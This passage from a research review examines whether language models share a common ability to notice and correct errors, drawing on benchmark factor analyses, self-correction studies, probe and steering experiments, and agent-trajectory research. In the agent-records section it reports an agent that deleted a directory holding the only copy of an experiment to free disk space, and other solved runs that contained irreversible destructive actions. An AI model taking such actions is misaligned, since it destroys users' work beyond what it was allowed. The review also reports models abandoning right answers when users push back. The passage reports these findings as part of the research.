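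The evidence for this decline is thin. With seven models, a correlation of 0.85 between two benchmarks has a 95 percent interval from 0.27 to 0.98. The earlier period was also about twice as long, and scores on the competition mathematics benchmark were rising by about 34 points a year, so general progress would have inflated the earlier figure more. The later models averaged 80 percent on the benchmarks, compared with 59 percent for the earlier ones, and correlations tend to shrink as scores approach the maximum because models differ less. Krakauer sees hints of a second component among still later models, but there are only four of them.

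### What remains after controlling for size

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that factor analyses of models often have poor construct validity because they mistake a model's size (the number of parameters, or values it learns in training) for an ability.

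Kearns analyzed 4,395 open models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, which range from detecting sarcasm to evaluating logical expressions. In the standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variation the tasks shared, and model size predicted 47 percent of the differences between models on that factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from each task, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Parallel analysis indicated five factors before this adjustment and six after.

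Most of the correlation therefore remains, but it need not reflect a general ability. Parameter count doesn't measure the amount or quality of a model's training data, or how recent its training methods are. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because the models on this leaderboard use only 64 architectures.

Kearns then built a statistical model that includes size and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability increases. In this model, the dominant factor split into two large ones, which accounted for 41 and 36 percent of the shared variation. Kearns attributes the split to including size, but a version with the same curve and without size produced nearly the same result, 41 and 37 percent, so the curve probably caused most of the split. When Zhu applied a similar transformation to newer models' scores, the first factor's share rose to 91.8 percent. Because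 the results are this sensitive to statistical choices, a single dominant factor is weak evidence for a single mechanism.

Controlling for size and date can also remove too much. Zhu notes that newer models have really improved, and the adjustment discards that improvement along with everything else that changes over time. If larger and newer models are better at both noticing errors and replanning, the unadjusted correlations correctly show that the two abilities rise together. The adjusted correlations are more useful for testing whether the abilities share a mechanism.

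### Card sorting for language models

None of Krakauer's core benchmarks scores error correction. A model that catches and fixes its own error halfway through a problem gets the same mark as one that never made the error. Zhu's four work benchmarks give models more chances to recover from errors, but their scores don't separate recovery from all the other skills the work requires.

Haznitrama and colleagues come closer with three tests adapted from neuropsychology, which they gave to ten models released in 2025. The first is a set of Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker completes a visual or symbolic pattern. The second is a search for tokens hidden in boxes, which tests whether the model avoids boxes it has already ruled out. The third is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which the students in Miyake and colleagues' study also took.

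In the models' version of card sorting, the rule changes without warning after five correct matches in a row. The score for each rule is 5 divided by the number of guesses the model needed, so a model that takes ten guesses scores 0.5. The model can see all its previous moves, so it does not need to remember them, but it must still work out the current rule. On text versions of the three tests, the best models matched or beat small groups of human volunteers. When weaker models sorted pictures of cards, most of their errors came after they had found the right rule. They stopped following it or went back to a rule that feedback had already excluded.

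The average score on the whole battery correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. With ten models, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.50 to 0.97. This suggests that the battery mostly tracks the general factor, but it doesn't show how closely card sorting does, because the average combines all three tests. Scores on one part of the battery, the picture version of Raven's matrices, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09.

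Haznitrama and colleagues also compared a hard text version of card sorting with a benchmark that measures how well models cope when the task changes during a conversation. The correlation was 0.24, with an interval from −0.46 to 0.76, so the two could be closely related or unrelated. The battery also has the task impurity problem that Miyake and colleagues described in people. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on one version of the box search with pictures alone and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description, although the text contained no new information. The lower score therefore reflects difficulty reading pictures more than difficulty keeping track of a search. Card sorting, like the human version, gives feedback after every card, so the score is weak evidence of whether a model can notice errors unaided.

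### Planning and deliberating as styles

Another approach is to look for consistent habits in what agents do. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, studied 27,803 trajectories from 80 models on 12 kinds of task. They had a language model label each step with the activities it contained, such as planning, reasoning, evaluating, reflecting or executing a command. They calculated measures from these labels, such as how often planning follows an evaluation, and adjusted them for the task and the harness. They kept 31 measures that were stable for a given model, consistent across tasks and different between models.

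Factor analysis of these measures produced two factors, which the researchers called planful and deliberate. A planful agent states what it will do next at almost every step, while a deliberate agent analyzes what it has just observed before it acts. Both factors reappeared when the researchers left out each kind of task in turn. Across models, task success correlated at 0.38 with planfulness and at 0.06 with deliberation.

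These factors describe styles rather than abilities, since an agent that often states plans scores as planful even if the plans are bad. Newer models tend to be more planful, with a correlation of 0.42, so some of the link between planfulness and success may come from general progress. The two styles appear separate partly because the method used makes the factors uncorrelated.

The Planfulness factor doesn't separate replanning after noticing a problem from planning often in general. Its loadings are 0.90 for how often planning follows an evaluation, 0.88 for how often it follows a reflection, and 0.85 for how often it follows more planning. None of these measures accounts for how much the agent plans overall, so an agent that plans at nearly every step will also plan after nearly every evaluation, whether or not it has found anything wrong.

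The labels for evaluation and reflection, the two closest to error-noticing, may also be unreliable. When a person labelled 56 of the same steps, they agreed with the language model on these two labels no more often than expected by chance. Only a handful of the 56 steps contained either activity, so the estimates of agreement are rough, but they give no reason to trust this part of the analysis.

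### Do general scores predict agents' performance?

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores on ordinary benchmarks are poor predictors of how well a model works as an agent. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair real software. If one general factor governed everything, ordinary benchmark scores should predict agent performance better than this.

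A gap that large can occur even with a strong general factor. When two benchmarks correlate at 0.80, models with the same score on one still vary on the other, with a standard deviation 60 percent as large as usual (√(1 − 0.80²) = 0.60). If SWE-bench scores had a standard deviation of 20 points across all models, it would be 12 points among models with the same MMLU score, and the best and worst of six such models would typically differ by about 30 points. The comparison also mixes stages of training, because the MMLU scores come from base models, before the training that turns them into assistants, and the SWE-bench scores come from the finished versions.

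Qin and colleagues' own benchmark is more informative about error-handling because it scores several agent skills separately in 14 base models. Four of its tasks are relevant here. In setup planning, the model picks the best plan for installing a piece of software. In error-handling, it picks the best solution to a problem a user reported during installation. In repair planning, it reads part of a successful repair and picks the next step. In bug-locating, it picks the faulty section of code. The following correlations are calculated from the published scores, before and after controlling for the logarithm of each model's parameter count.

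| Pair of scores | Correlation | Controlling for size |
|---|---|---|
| Setup planning and error-handling | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Setup planning and repair planning | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Error-handling and repair planning | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Error-handling and bug-locating | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Setup planning and bug-locating | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Repair planning and bug-locating | 0.47 | 0.26 |

Every correlation is positive, as expected if there is a general factor, and every one shrinks when model size is held constant. The highest is between planning and error-handling, but those two tasks have nearly the same format, which weakens it as evidence for a single capacity. In both, the model has to recognize a correct list of steps among altered copies with steps missing, added or out of order. When error-handling is paired with repair planning, which has a different format, the correlation falls to 0.50 after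 controlling for size, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.82.

Bug-locating scores ranged only from 22 to 34 percent, so chance may explain much of the difference between models, which would weaken the last three correlations. Ten of the 14 models belong to four families. Most importantly, the models in these tasks judged other people's errors and plans and never had to notice that one of their own steps had gone wrong.

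### What would settle the matter

A better set of tests would separately score how well models notice errors, locate them, correct them and replan, in several unrelated domains such as arithmetic, software, travel booking and literature searches. It would include errors the models make themselves, and it would score each ability on separate runs so that luck in one run doesn't affect several scores and inflate their correlations. Task completion rates couldn't replace these scores, because the agents that recover best don't always complete the most tasks.

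The sample would need to be large and varied. With 150 models, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.15 to 0.44, but only if the models are reasonably independent. Counting one model at five effort settings as five cases would make the calculated interval too narrow. The researchers would also need to record each model's size, training compute, release date and ordinary skill in each domain.

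Researchers could then use Zhu's predictive test to address the question directly. They would first use models' general benchmark scores, size, release date and skill at travel booking to predict how well the models correct errors in that domain. They would then add the models' correction scores from arithmetic and software as predictors. If this improved predictions for models not used to fit them, correction would have something in common across domains beyond general ability. To test whether replanning shares this common element, they would predict replanning scores in one domain from error-noticing scores in the others.

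## Controlled tests of models checking and correcting their own answers

To test how well a model handles its own errors, which benchmark scores don't show, researchers can ask it a question and then ask it to check its answer. In intrinsic self-correction, the model checks its answer without outside help, such as a failing test, an answer key or an error message. Most of these experiments use short questions with known answers, so they provide much more evidence about noticing and correcting errors than about replanning during a long task.

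### From the 2023 finding to reasoning models

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) reports that accuracy fell on every benchmark Huang, Chen and colleagues used. Earlier papers had reported improvements, but some critics attribute these to feedback based on the correct answers, according to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026). A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues, summarized in *Cross-Context Review* (2026), found no case in which prompting a model to give itself feedback had worked, except on tasks exceptionally suited to it.

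A model can correct many errors and still lose accuracy, because it may also abandon right answers. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, expresses this as

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

where a is the share of answers that were right at first, c is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and k is the share of right answers that it abandons. Suppose a model gets 80 percent of its answers right, then corrects 30 percent of the wrong ones and abandons 10 percent of the right ones. It gains 6 percentage points and loses 8, so its accuracy falls by 2 points. A model with only 60 percent right at first would gain 6 points overall at the same rates. A fall in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot correct errors.

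The models have also changed since 2023. Developers now use reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers to train reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer. These models often backtrack, dropping a line of reasoning or a candidate answer and trying another. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, cite research that attributes much of these models' advantage in accuracy to backtracking. A reasoning model may therefore have corrected several errors before it gives the answer a researcher asks it to check. The check then tests only whether the model can catch the errors it missed the first time.

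### Detection without correction, and the reverse

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* gave three models 500 grade-school maths problems each and collected their wrong solutions. It asked each model whether each of these solutions was correct, and separately asked it to check every step and fix any errors. It also gave the model a hint about which step was wrong, and let it check and solve the problem again for up to three rounds.

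| Model | Right at first | Errors detected | Errors corrected | Corrected with a hint | Corrected within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% |

All three models are old, and none is a reasoning model. Claude 3 Haiku detected an eighth as many of its errors as GPT-3.5 did, but corrected about the same share. A model can correct an error without detecting it by solving the problem again and getting a different answer.

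The detection rates are less informative than they look because the study calculated them only for wrong solutions. A model that called every solution wrong would detect 100 percent of its errors. GPT-3.5 may simply have been more likely than Claude 3 Haiku to call any solution wrong.

The study also concludes that stronger models correct a smaller share of their errors, because the errors they still make are harder to fix. But DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors and corrected five, so the 95 percent interval for its correction rate runs from 6 to 35 percent, which includes the other two models' rates.

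The study did not measure how accurately the models located errors. Its hints were the models' own guesses about which step was wrong, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku corrected only about half as many errors with these hints as without them. If many of the guesses were wrong, the hints would have directed the models to the wrong step. That explanation would fit Tyen and colleagues' evidence that locating errors is the bottleneck.

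Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, also had models check their correct answers, so the results can separate skill at detecting errors from a tendency to reject answers. Two non-reasoning models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered thousands of trivia questions, then judged whether each answer was correct and answered again.

Qwen rejected 50 percent of its wrong answers and Gemma 31 percent. But Qwen also rejected 5 percent of its right answers, and Gemma 2 percent. The measure d′, which takes both rates into account, was almost the same for the two models (1.63 for Qwen and 1.67 for Gemma). Qwen therefore caught a larger share of its errors mainly because it rejected answers more readily, whether right or wrong.

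A model's verdict on its first answer strongly predicted whether it would change the answer. Gemma changed 97 percent of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27 percent of the wrong answers it had accepted. But when it changed a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time, whether or not it had noticed the error. Gemma's stated confidence in its first answer predicted which changes would succeed no better than chance.

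On trivia questions, when the model notices an error it tries to correct it, but whether it succeeds presumably depends on whether it can recall the right fact. The gap between noticing and correcting should be smaller when there are fewer possible answers. In a second task with only three possible answers, when Gemma correctly rejected its first answer and changed it, the new answer was right 90 percent of the time.

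### Self-Correction Bench

Gemma was better at rejecting wrong answers that it had not written. When Kumaran and colleagues gave it plausible wrong answers from another source, its d′ was 2.57, compared with 1.78 for its own answers to the same questions. Gemma had answered most of those questions correctly, so it usually had the information needed to reject the substitute. It was less likely to have that information for the questions it had got wrong. This is a simpler explanation for the difference than leniency toward its own work.

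*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) avoids this problem by putting the same error in two places. In one condition, the error appears in the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it, and the model continues from there. In the other, the error appears in the user's message. For example, the error might be answering 3 to the question "What is 1 + 1?" If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, lack of knowledge cannot explain the failure.

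Tsui calculates the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's reply / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

On the easiest questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7 percent of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7 percent when it was in its own reply. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, was 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57 percent. Among 14 open non-reasoning models, the average blind spot over three sets of problems was 64.5 percent. Adding "Wait" after the error in the model's reply reduced that average by 89.3 percent. The table shows the 14 models' average accuracy.

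| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 trivial questions about numbers and letters | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| 1,313 grade-school maths problems with an invented error | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| 448 harder maths problems with an error from a model's real solution | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

"Wait" doesn't identify or locate the error, and adding it involves no further training. If one word can restore most of the missing accuracy, the models must already have been able to find and fix these errors, but nothing in their own replies triggered that ability.

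That does not show that the models could notice errors unaided, since "Wait" suggests that something may be wrong. Every problem in the benchmark also contains an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer. They provide information about c in Lee's formula, but not k. The two conditions also differ in what the model has to do. It has to reply to a user's message, but it can stop after an error in its own reply, as one model did after giving 3 as the sum of 1 and 1. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the error's apparent author from the effect of its position in the conversation.

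Models with a large blind spot on one set of problems tended to have a large one on the others. Tsui describes these correlations as moderate. Correlating the published accuracies after errors in the models' own replies gives coefficients of 0.72 between the trivial questions and the grade-school problems, 0.56 between the grade-school and harder problems, and 0.49 between the trivial questions and the harder problems.

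This partly supports the across-task claim, but only for how readily models correct themselves in fairly similar tasks. With 14 models, the 95 percent interval for the lowest correlation runs from −0.06 to 0.81. Eleven of the models belong to the Qwen or Llama families, and the accuracies partly reflect skill at maths. However, Tsui found a similar average blind spot of 62.8 percent when four models did logic puzzles and tracked objects that people swapped.

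The blind spot probably matters much less for the errors that models make in ordinary use. Tsui took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models corrected only 4 to 11 percent of these errors, perhaps because they did not know enough to fix the rest. Tsui therefore treats the 64.5 percent as a result of the controlled design, not as an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in practice.

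Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some did slightly better with errors in their own replies. The clearest comparison involves Qwen3-14B, which can run with or without reasoning. How well it seemed to correct itself depended heavily on how it ran. After an error in its own reply, its average accuracy was 12 percent without reasoning, 87 percent without reasoning but with "Wait" added, and 84 percent with reasoning.

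### Where the blind spot comes from

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But" and "However", in datasets that developers use to turn a language model into an assistant. In five ordinary datasets, the median example contained none of these words. In two datasets of reasoning models' output, the medians were 30 and 170. People who write example answers usually remove their false starts, so a model trained on those answers gets few examples of a writer catching an error midway. Fine-tuning one model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76 percent.

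Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical theory instead. Under their formula, however, adding any word would restore correction in exactly the cases where they predict a blind spot.

If the position of a text affects whether a model catches errors in it, moving the text should help. *Cross-Context Review* proposes having a model review its work in a new session, where the work is presented as outside material. This is plausible, but the paper did not measure the blind spot itself, and a new session also removes the reasoning that led to the error.

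### Which tasks benefit from a second look

Stav and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each model answered a question and then revised its answer without outside feedback. In some tasks, it wrote a critique before revising. Averaged over the models, revision improved scores on every benchmark, unlike in Huang and colleagues' 2023 study.

The largest improvements came on satisfiability problems, where the model must find a combination of true and false values that makes a logical formula true. A solution can be very hard to find but is easy to check by putting the values into the formula. Revision removed between 46 and 74 percent of four models' errors, and all of the few errors Gemini 3 Pro Preview had made. At most 2.1 percent of all answers to these problems changed from right to wrong.

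Revision was less useful when answers were harder to check. On a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75 percent of all its answers from wrong to right and 13.25 percent from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Two other language models rated each type of problem in this benchmark on how easily a model could verify an answer and how much reasoning it required. Improvement correlated at 0.65 with ease of verification and at 0.54 with the amount of reasoning required. In the word game Codenames, where there is no single right clue, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue about 99 percent of the time and scored lower.

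These results suggest that a model's ability to notice errors depends heavily on whether the task provides a way to check for them. This makes the within-task claim more plausible for tasks where answers are easy to check, since the same check exposes an error and confirms the repair. But Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a fresh second attempt, so some of the improvement, especially on problems that require long reasoning, may come from the extra computation rather than from noticing an error.

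### A signal for rejecting an answer

Researchers can use probes to test whether error-noticing depends on the same signal in different tasks. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to produce a score. Researchers choose the weights using examples with known outcomes, such as whether the model later rejected its answer, then test the probe on new examples.

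Researchers usually measure a probe's success by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen answer that the model rejected than to a randomly chosen answer that it accepted. A probe that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether Gemma would reject its own answer, using Gemma's activations at the line break right after the answer. These activations come before the request to judge the answer, so they cannot reflect it. The probe predicted Gemma's verdict with an AUROC of 0.99. Among wrong answers alone, it scored 0.96, while a combination of Gemma's stated confidence and the probability it had assigned to its answer scored 0.72. Because the probe predicts Gemma's verdict, it misses most of the errors that Gemma misses.

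To find out whether Gemma uses this signal, Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations. When they scrambled the activations representing the answer, Gemma's d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in a single middle layer, brought it back to 0.89. Restoring them one token later had no effect, although a probe could read the verdict there too. Erasing only the signal at the line break did not lower d′, apparently because the last token of the answer carried much the same information.

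They interpret this as evidence that Gemma evaluates an answer through a process partly separate from the one that produced it. Otherwise, there would be no reason to expect a model that always gives its most probable answer to reject that answer. Rabbitt's account of quick human decisions, by contrast, involves only one process. Even so, Gemma's two processes may draw on much of the same knowledge, so they could easily fail together.

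### Testing the signal on another task

In the second task, Gemma had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither (neutral). Kumaran and colleagues used only the trials in the neutral category, because Gemma rarely changed its answer in the other two. They trained probes on each task and tested them on both. The table shows the AUROC for two predictions.

| What the probe predicted | Trained and tested on trivia | Trained and tested on sentence pairs | Trained on sentence pairs, tested on trivia | Trained on trivia, tested on sentence pairs |
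|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Gemma would reject its answer | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Whether the new answer would be right, when Gemma changed a wrong one | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

The probe for rejecting answers worked almost as well on trivia when it was trained on sentence pairs as when it was trained on trivia, but a probe trained on trivia was barely better than chance on sentence pairs. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the probe trained on sentence pairs learned a general signal that is also present in trivia, while the trivia probe relied on features specific to trivia. For example, the trivia probe might have learned to recognize obscure subjects, which would help little in comparing two sentences. The successful transfer is more informative than the failure because a probe can miss a shared signal that exists.

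Probes trained to predict whether a changed answer would be right did not transfer between the two tasks. The trivia probe was weak even on trivia, but the sentence-pair probe scored 0.86 on its own task and fell to chance on trivia. This fits the behavioural result that Gemma's success at correcting an answer did not depend on having noticed the error. In this model, noticing errors seems to involve something common to both tasks, while correcting them seems to depend on knowledge specific to each. The evidence comes from only one model and two tasks, neither of which involved replanning.

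### Giving in to pushback and correcting an error

When a user asks "Are you sure?", a model may correct a wrong answer or give up a right one. If both changes came from a single tendency to change answers, much apparent self-correction would not involve noticing errors. Lee tested whether they did with four small open models, which answered multiple-choice questions and then faced a user who doubted the answer without giving a reason.

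The result depended on how much the model could write before giving its final answer. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12 percent of its wrong answers and abandoned 8 percent of its right ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43 percent and abandoned 14 percent, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The higher limit raised the rate of corrections far more than the rate of abandoned right answers.

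Lee then trained a probe on wrong answers only, to predict which ones the model would correct. The probe used activations from after the user's challenge but before the model's reply. Lee tested it on right answers to see whether it could also predict which ones the model would abandon. With short replies, its AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.69 across three models and various layers, so the two kinds of change shared a modest signal. With long replies, its AUROC ranged from 0.41 to 0.60, and the probe added no predictive power beyond the model's initial confidence.

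One possible explanation is that long replies made the outcome harder to predict from anything that came before them. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because initial confidence was a slightly better predictor of which right answers the models would abandon when replies were long. Lee concludes that a model with no room to reason mostly has a general tendency to change or keep its answer, and that reasoning separates correcting errors from giving in.

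Lee also tried steering, which adds a chosen pattern, called a direction, to a model's activations as it works. The direction is usually the difference between the average activations in two kinds of case. In Qwen3-4B, one direction reduced the share of right answers the model abandoned from 6.1 percent to zero, but it also reduced the share of wrong answers the model corrected from 13.8 to 1.5 percent. No direction made the model abandon fewer right answers without also making it correct fewer wrong ones. However, nearly all the steering experiments made the model answer without reasoning first, so they do not show whether steering could separate the two effects when the model does reason first.

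### Directions that trigger correction and backtracking

Tsui investigated the blind spot by steering, which shifts a model's activations in a chosen direction. The direction was the difference between the model's activations when an error was in its own reply and when the same error was in a user's message. Shifting the activations toward the user-message case raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the grade-school problems from 2 to 26 percent, while a random direction had no effect. The same direction also raised accuracy on the trivial questions and the harder problems.

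Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, yet it improved accuracy much more. So there must be at least two ways to trigger correction in these models, and they seem nearly independent. Tsui suggests that correcting an error depends on knowing how to fix it, on who appears to have written it, and on whether something prompts the model to check again. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that there is a single mechanism, although all three factors could still contribute to the same final checking process.

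To study how reasoning training produces backtracking, Ward and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no assistant training, with a reasoning version trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They had both models read the same reasoning and used each model's activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before each point where the text backtracked to calculate a direction for that model. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack more, about as effectively as the reasoning model's own direction did, but neither direction made the base model backtrack.

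The base model therefore already had an internal signal related to backtracking, but the signal led to backtracking only in the reasoning model. Like the effect of "Wait", this suggests that training can connect an existing signal to a new response. The signal is only part of the mechanism, because the reasoning model sometimes backtracked without it and sometimes carried on when it was present. The study tested only one pair of models.

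Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied three larger reasoning models, each with 32 billion parameters. Each time a model proposed an answer, they asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They computed a confidence direction from the difference in activations between high and low ratings, and a commitment direction from the difference in activations between a model's last proposal and its earlier ones.

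Adding the confidence direction made the models 22 to 34 percentage points less likely to follow a proposal with a word such as "Wait", and subtracting it made them 36 to 42 points more likely to do so. The commitment direction had a similar effect on backtracking but little effect on confidence. Switching from subtracting it to adding it raised confidence ratings by 0.6 to 1.2 points, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 for the confidence direction. We would expect this difference if confidence affects the decision to backtrack, while the commitment direction acts closer to the choice of words.

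Cheng and colleagues derived confidence directions from five benchmarks in maths, science and general knowledge. The stronger evidence that these directions reflect a general signal is that a direction from one benchmark could also change how often a model backtracked on the others. The directions were also very similar, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85, where 1 means identical. This is weaker evidence because Lee found similarities of 0.6 to 0.9 between directions calculated in a similar way, even after shuffling the labels, which should have removed any real relationship.

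Most of this backtracking did not correct a final answer. The models proposed an answer about eight times per problem on average, but in about 87 percent of runs every proposal was the same. They may have fixed errors in their working before the first proposal, which these figures don't count. Still, counting how often a model writes "Wait" would greatly overstate how often it notices an error. When Cheng and colleagues added the confidence direction partway through a run, the models made about four fewer proposals and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens, with little loss of accuracy.

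The steering experiments show that confidence can affect backtracking, but they don't measure how much it does in normal use. Without steering, activations along the confidence direction correlated with committing to an answer at 0.49 and 0.64 in the two models whose training included reinforcement learning. In the third model, which learned by imitating another model's reasoning, the correlation was zero. Cheng and colleagues suggest testing whether reinforcement learning strengthens this link. If it does, a model could learn to act on low confidence without getting better at noticing errors.

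## Records of AI agents at work: who notices mistakes and who recovers

Most controlled tests of self-correction use short questions, where a model can repair an error by changing its answer. In a long task, an error can also change files, accounts or web pages, so the agent may have to notice the error, undo the damage and replan. In 2026, several research groups studied how agents do this, some by marking the errors in records of finished runs and others by restarting agents from a point just after an error.

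### Noticing and recovering in three kinds of work

Rahman and colleagues collected 2,518 agent runs: 1,851 from tasks in a text terminal, 565 from software repair and 102 from analyses of biological data. Two people independently looked for the first error in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement between the first two was 0.77 on whether a run went wrong and 0.73 on where it did, with 0 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The agents recovered, meaning they still solved the whole task, in 30.5 percent of the 1,122 runs that had an error.

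To measure noticing, the researchers had language models read the agent's later reasoning and judge whether it acknowledged the error. Agents did so in 61.5 percent of these runs, but usually only after the environment produced an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the error in only about one run in seven.

The software agents overlooked their first error in 76 percent of cases but still solved the task 72 percent of the time. The terminal agents usually noticed, yet they solved only 19 percent of the tasks. The science agents tended both to overlook their errors and to fail, though there were few of these runs. (The paper calls the terminal tasks "computer use", a term that other studies reserve for agents that click and type in desktop applications.)

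Agents were hardly more likely to recover from an error when they had noticed it. If noticing and recovering were one capacity, they should have recovered more often in the runs where they noticed. Software agents recovered 76 percent of the time whether or not they had noticed the error. Terminal agents recovered 18 percent of the time when they had noticed and 16 percent when they had not. (The software figures are above the overall 72 percent, perhaps because one of the software harnesses does not record the agent's reasoning.) If we pool all the runs, noticing seems to make recovery less likely, but only because most of the noticing happened in terminal tasks, where recovery was rare.

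This is evidence against the within-task claim, but agents mostly noticed errors that had produced an error message, and those may have been the more damaging ones. The severity of those errors could have hidden a benefit from noticing them. Rahman and colleagues describe their results on noticing, recovery and differences between domains as "directional".

### Does feedback from the environment explain the difference?

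Rahman and colleagues attribute the contrast between software and terminal work to feedback from the environment. In software repair, tests show whether something is wrong and whether a repair has worked, so an agent can fix a fault without realizing that its own earlier step caused it. Terminal tasks usually have no such check, so an agent that knows it has gone wrong may have no way to tell whether its next attempt has worked.

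The mix of models probably doesn't explain that contrast, because the same five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, produced both sets of runs, though possibly in different proportions. The comparison with science is less reliable because the science runs came from eight models, of which only GPT-5 was also in the other sets.

Task difficulty explains more of the difference between the software and terminal results. The published figures imply that agents solved about 78 percent of the software tasks and 51 percent of the terminal tasks when their runs contained no marked error, so the terminal tasks were harder. In runs with an error, success was about 6 percentage points lower on software tasks and about 32 points lower on terminal tasks. Difficulty alone would not obviously produce such different drops, though it could contribute if terminal errors tend to happen on the hardest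 tasks or do more damage.

The feedback explanation fits these figures, but the researchers didn't vary the feedback. It also explains the confirming of repairs better than the noticing of errors, since terminals print plenty of error messages and the terminal agents noticed more errors than the software agents did. A direct test would give terminal agents a way to check their work and remove the tests from software agents. Stav and colleagues found that models revise best when answers are easy to check, which suggests that both changes would matter.

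If the explanation is right, a high recovery rate in software is weaker evidence of the agent's own ability than it seems, because the test suite detects some of the errors. The same agent could recover often in one environment and rarely in another without any change in its abilities.

### How errors spread through a run

After a correct step, agents got the next step wrong 3.0 percent of the time in software tasks and 5.3 percent in terminal tasks. After a wrong step, they got the next one wrong 40.4 percent of the time in software and 58.1 percent in terminal tasks, or 11 to 14 times as often. Runs with an error averaged 7.5 wrong steps in terminal tasks and 2.8 in software.

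A few very bad runs can make errors more common after a wrong step than after a correct one, even if one error doesn't lead to the next. Suppose 60 percent of steps are wrong in one run out of ten, 1 percent are wrong in the other nine, and no error causes another. A step would then be wrong 52 percent of the time after a wrong step and 3.5 percent of the time after a correct one, a ratio of about 15.

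The content of the errors gives better evidence that they spread. Rahman and colleagues had language models sort 6,967 errors into fresh ones and consequences of earlier ones. The share of fresh errors fell from 58 percent in the first third of a run to 39 percent in the last. Failures of reasoning and planning made up 46 percent of first errors but only 35 percent of all errors. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 24 percent of first errors and 45 percent of all errors. Many of the most visible errors therefore result from a bad belief or plan several steps earlier.

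About 84 percent of failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct, so the end of a failed run rarely shows what went wrong. The agent did not necessarily think it had succeeded in these runs, because a final step that just reads a file also counts as correct.

Successful runs can also contain errors. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. It then finished its task, so the benchmark scored the run as solved. The number of solved runs judged to include an irreversible, destructive action ranged from 3 to 14, depending on which language model judged them.

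Six leading models had trouble finding the first error in a failed run, even when given the whole trajectory. The best identified the exact step in 26.8 percent of failed software runs and 32.3 percent of failed terminal runs, although a small verifier trained for this task did better. Deciding whether a run contained any error was easier, but performance depended on the kind of work. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 92 percent of the faulty terminal runs and 32 percent of the faulty software runs, while GPT-5.5 flagged 98 percent and 82 percent. The models were judging other agents' errors, and part of the difference between the models reflects how readily each one flagged errors.

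### Restarting different agents from the same error

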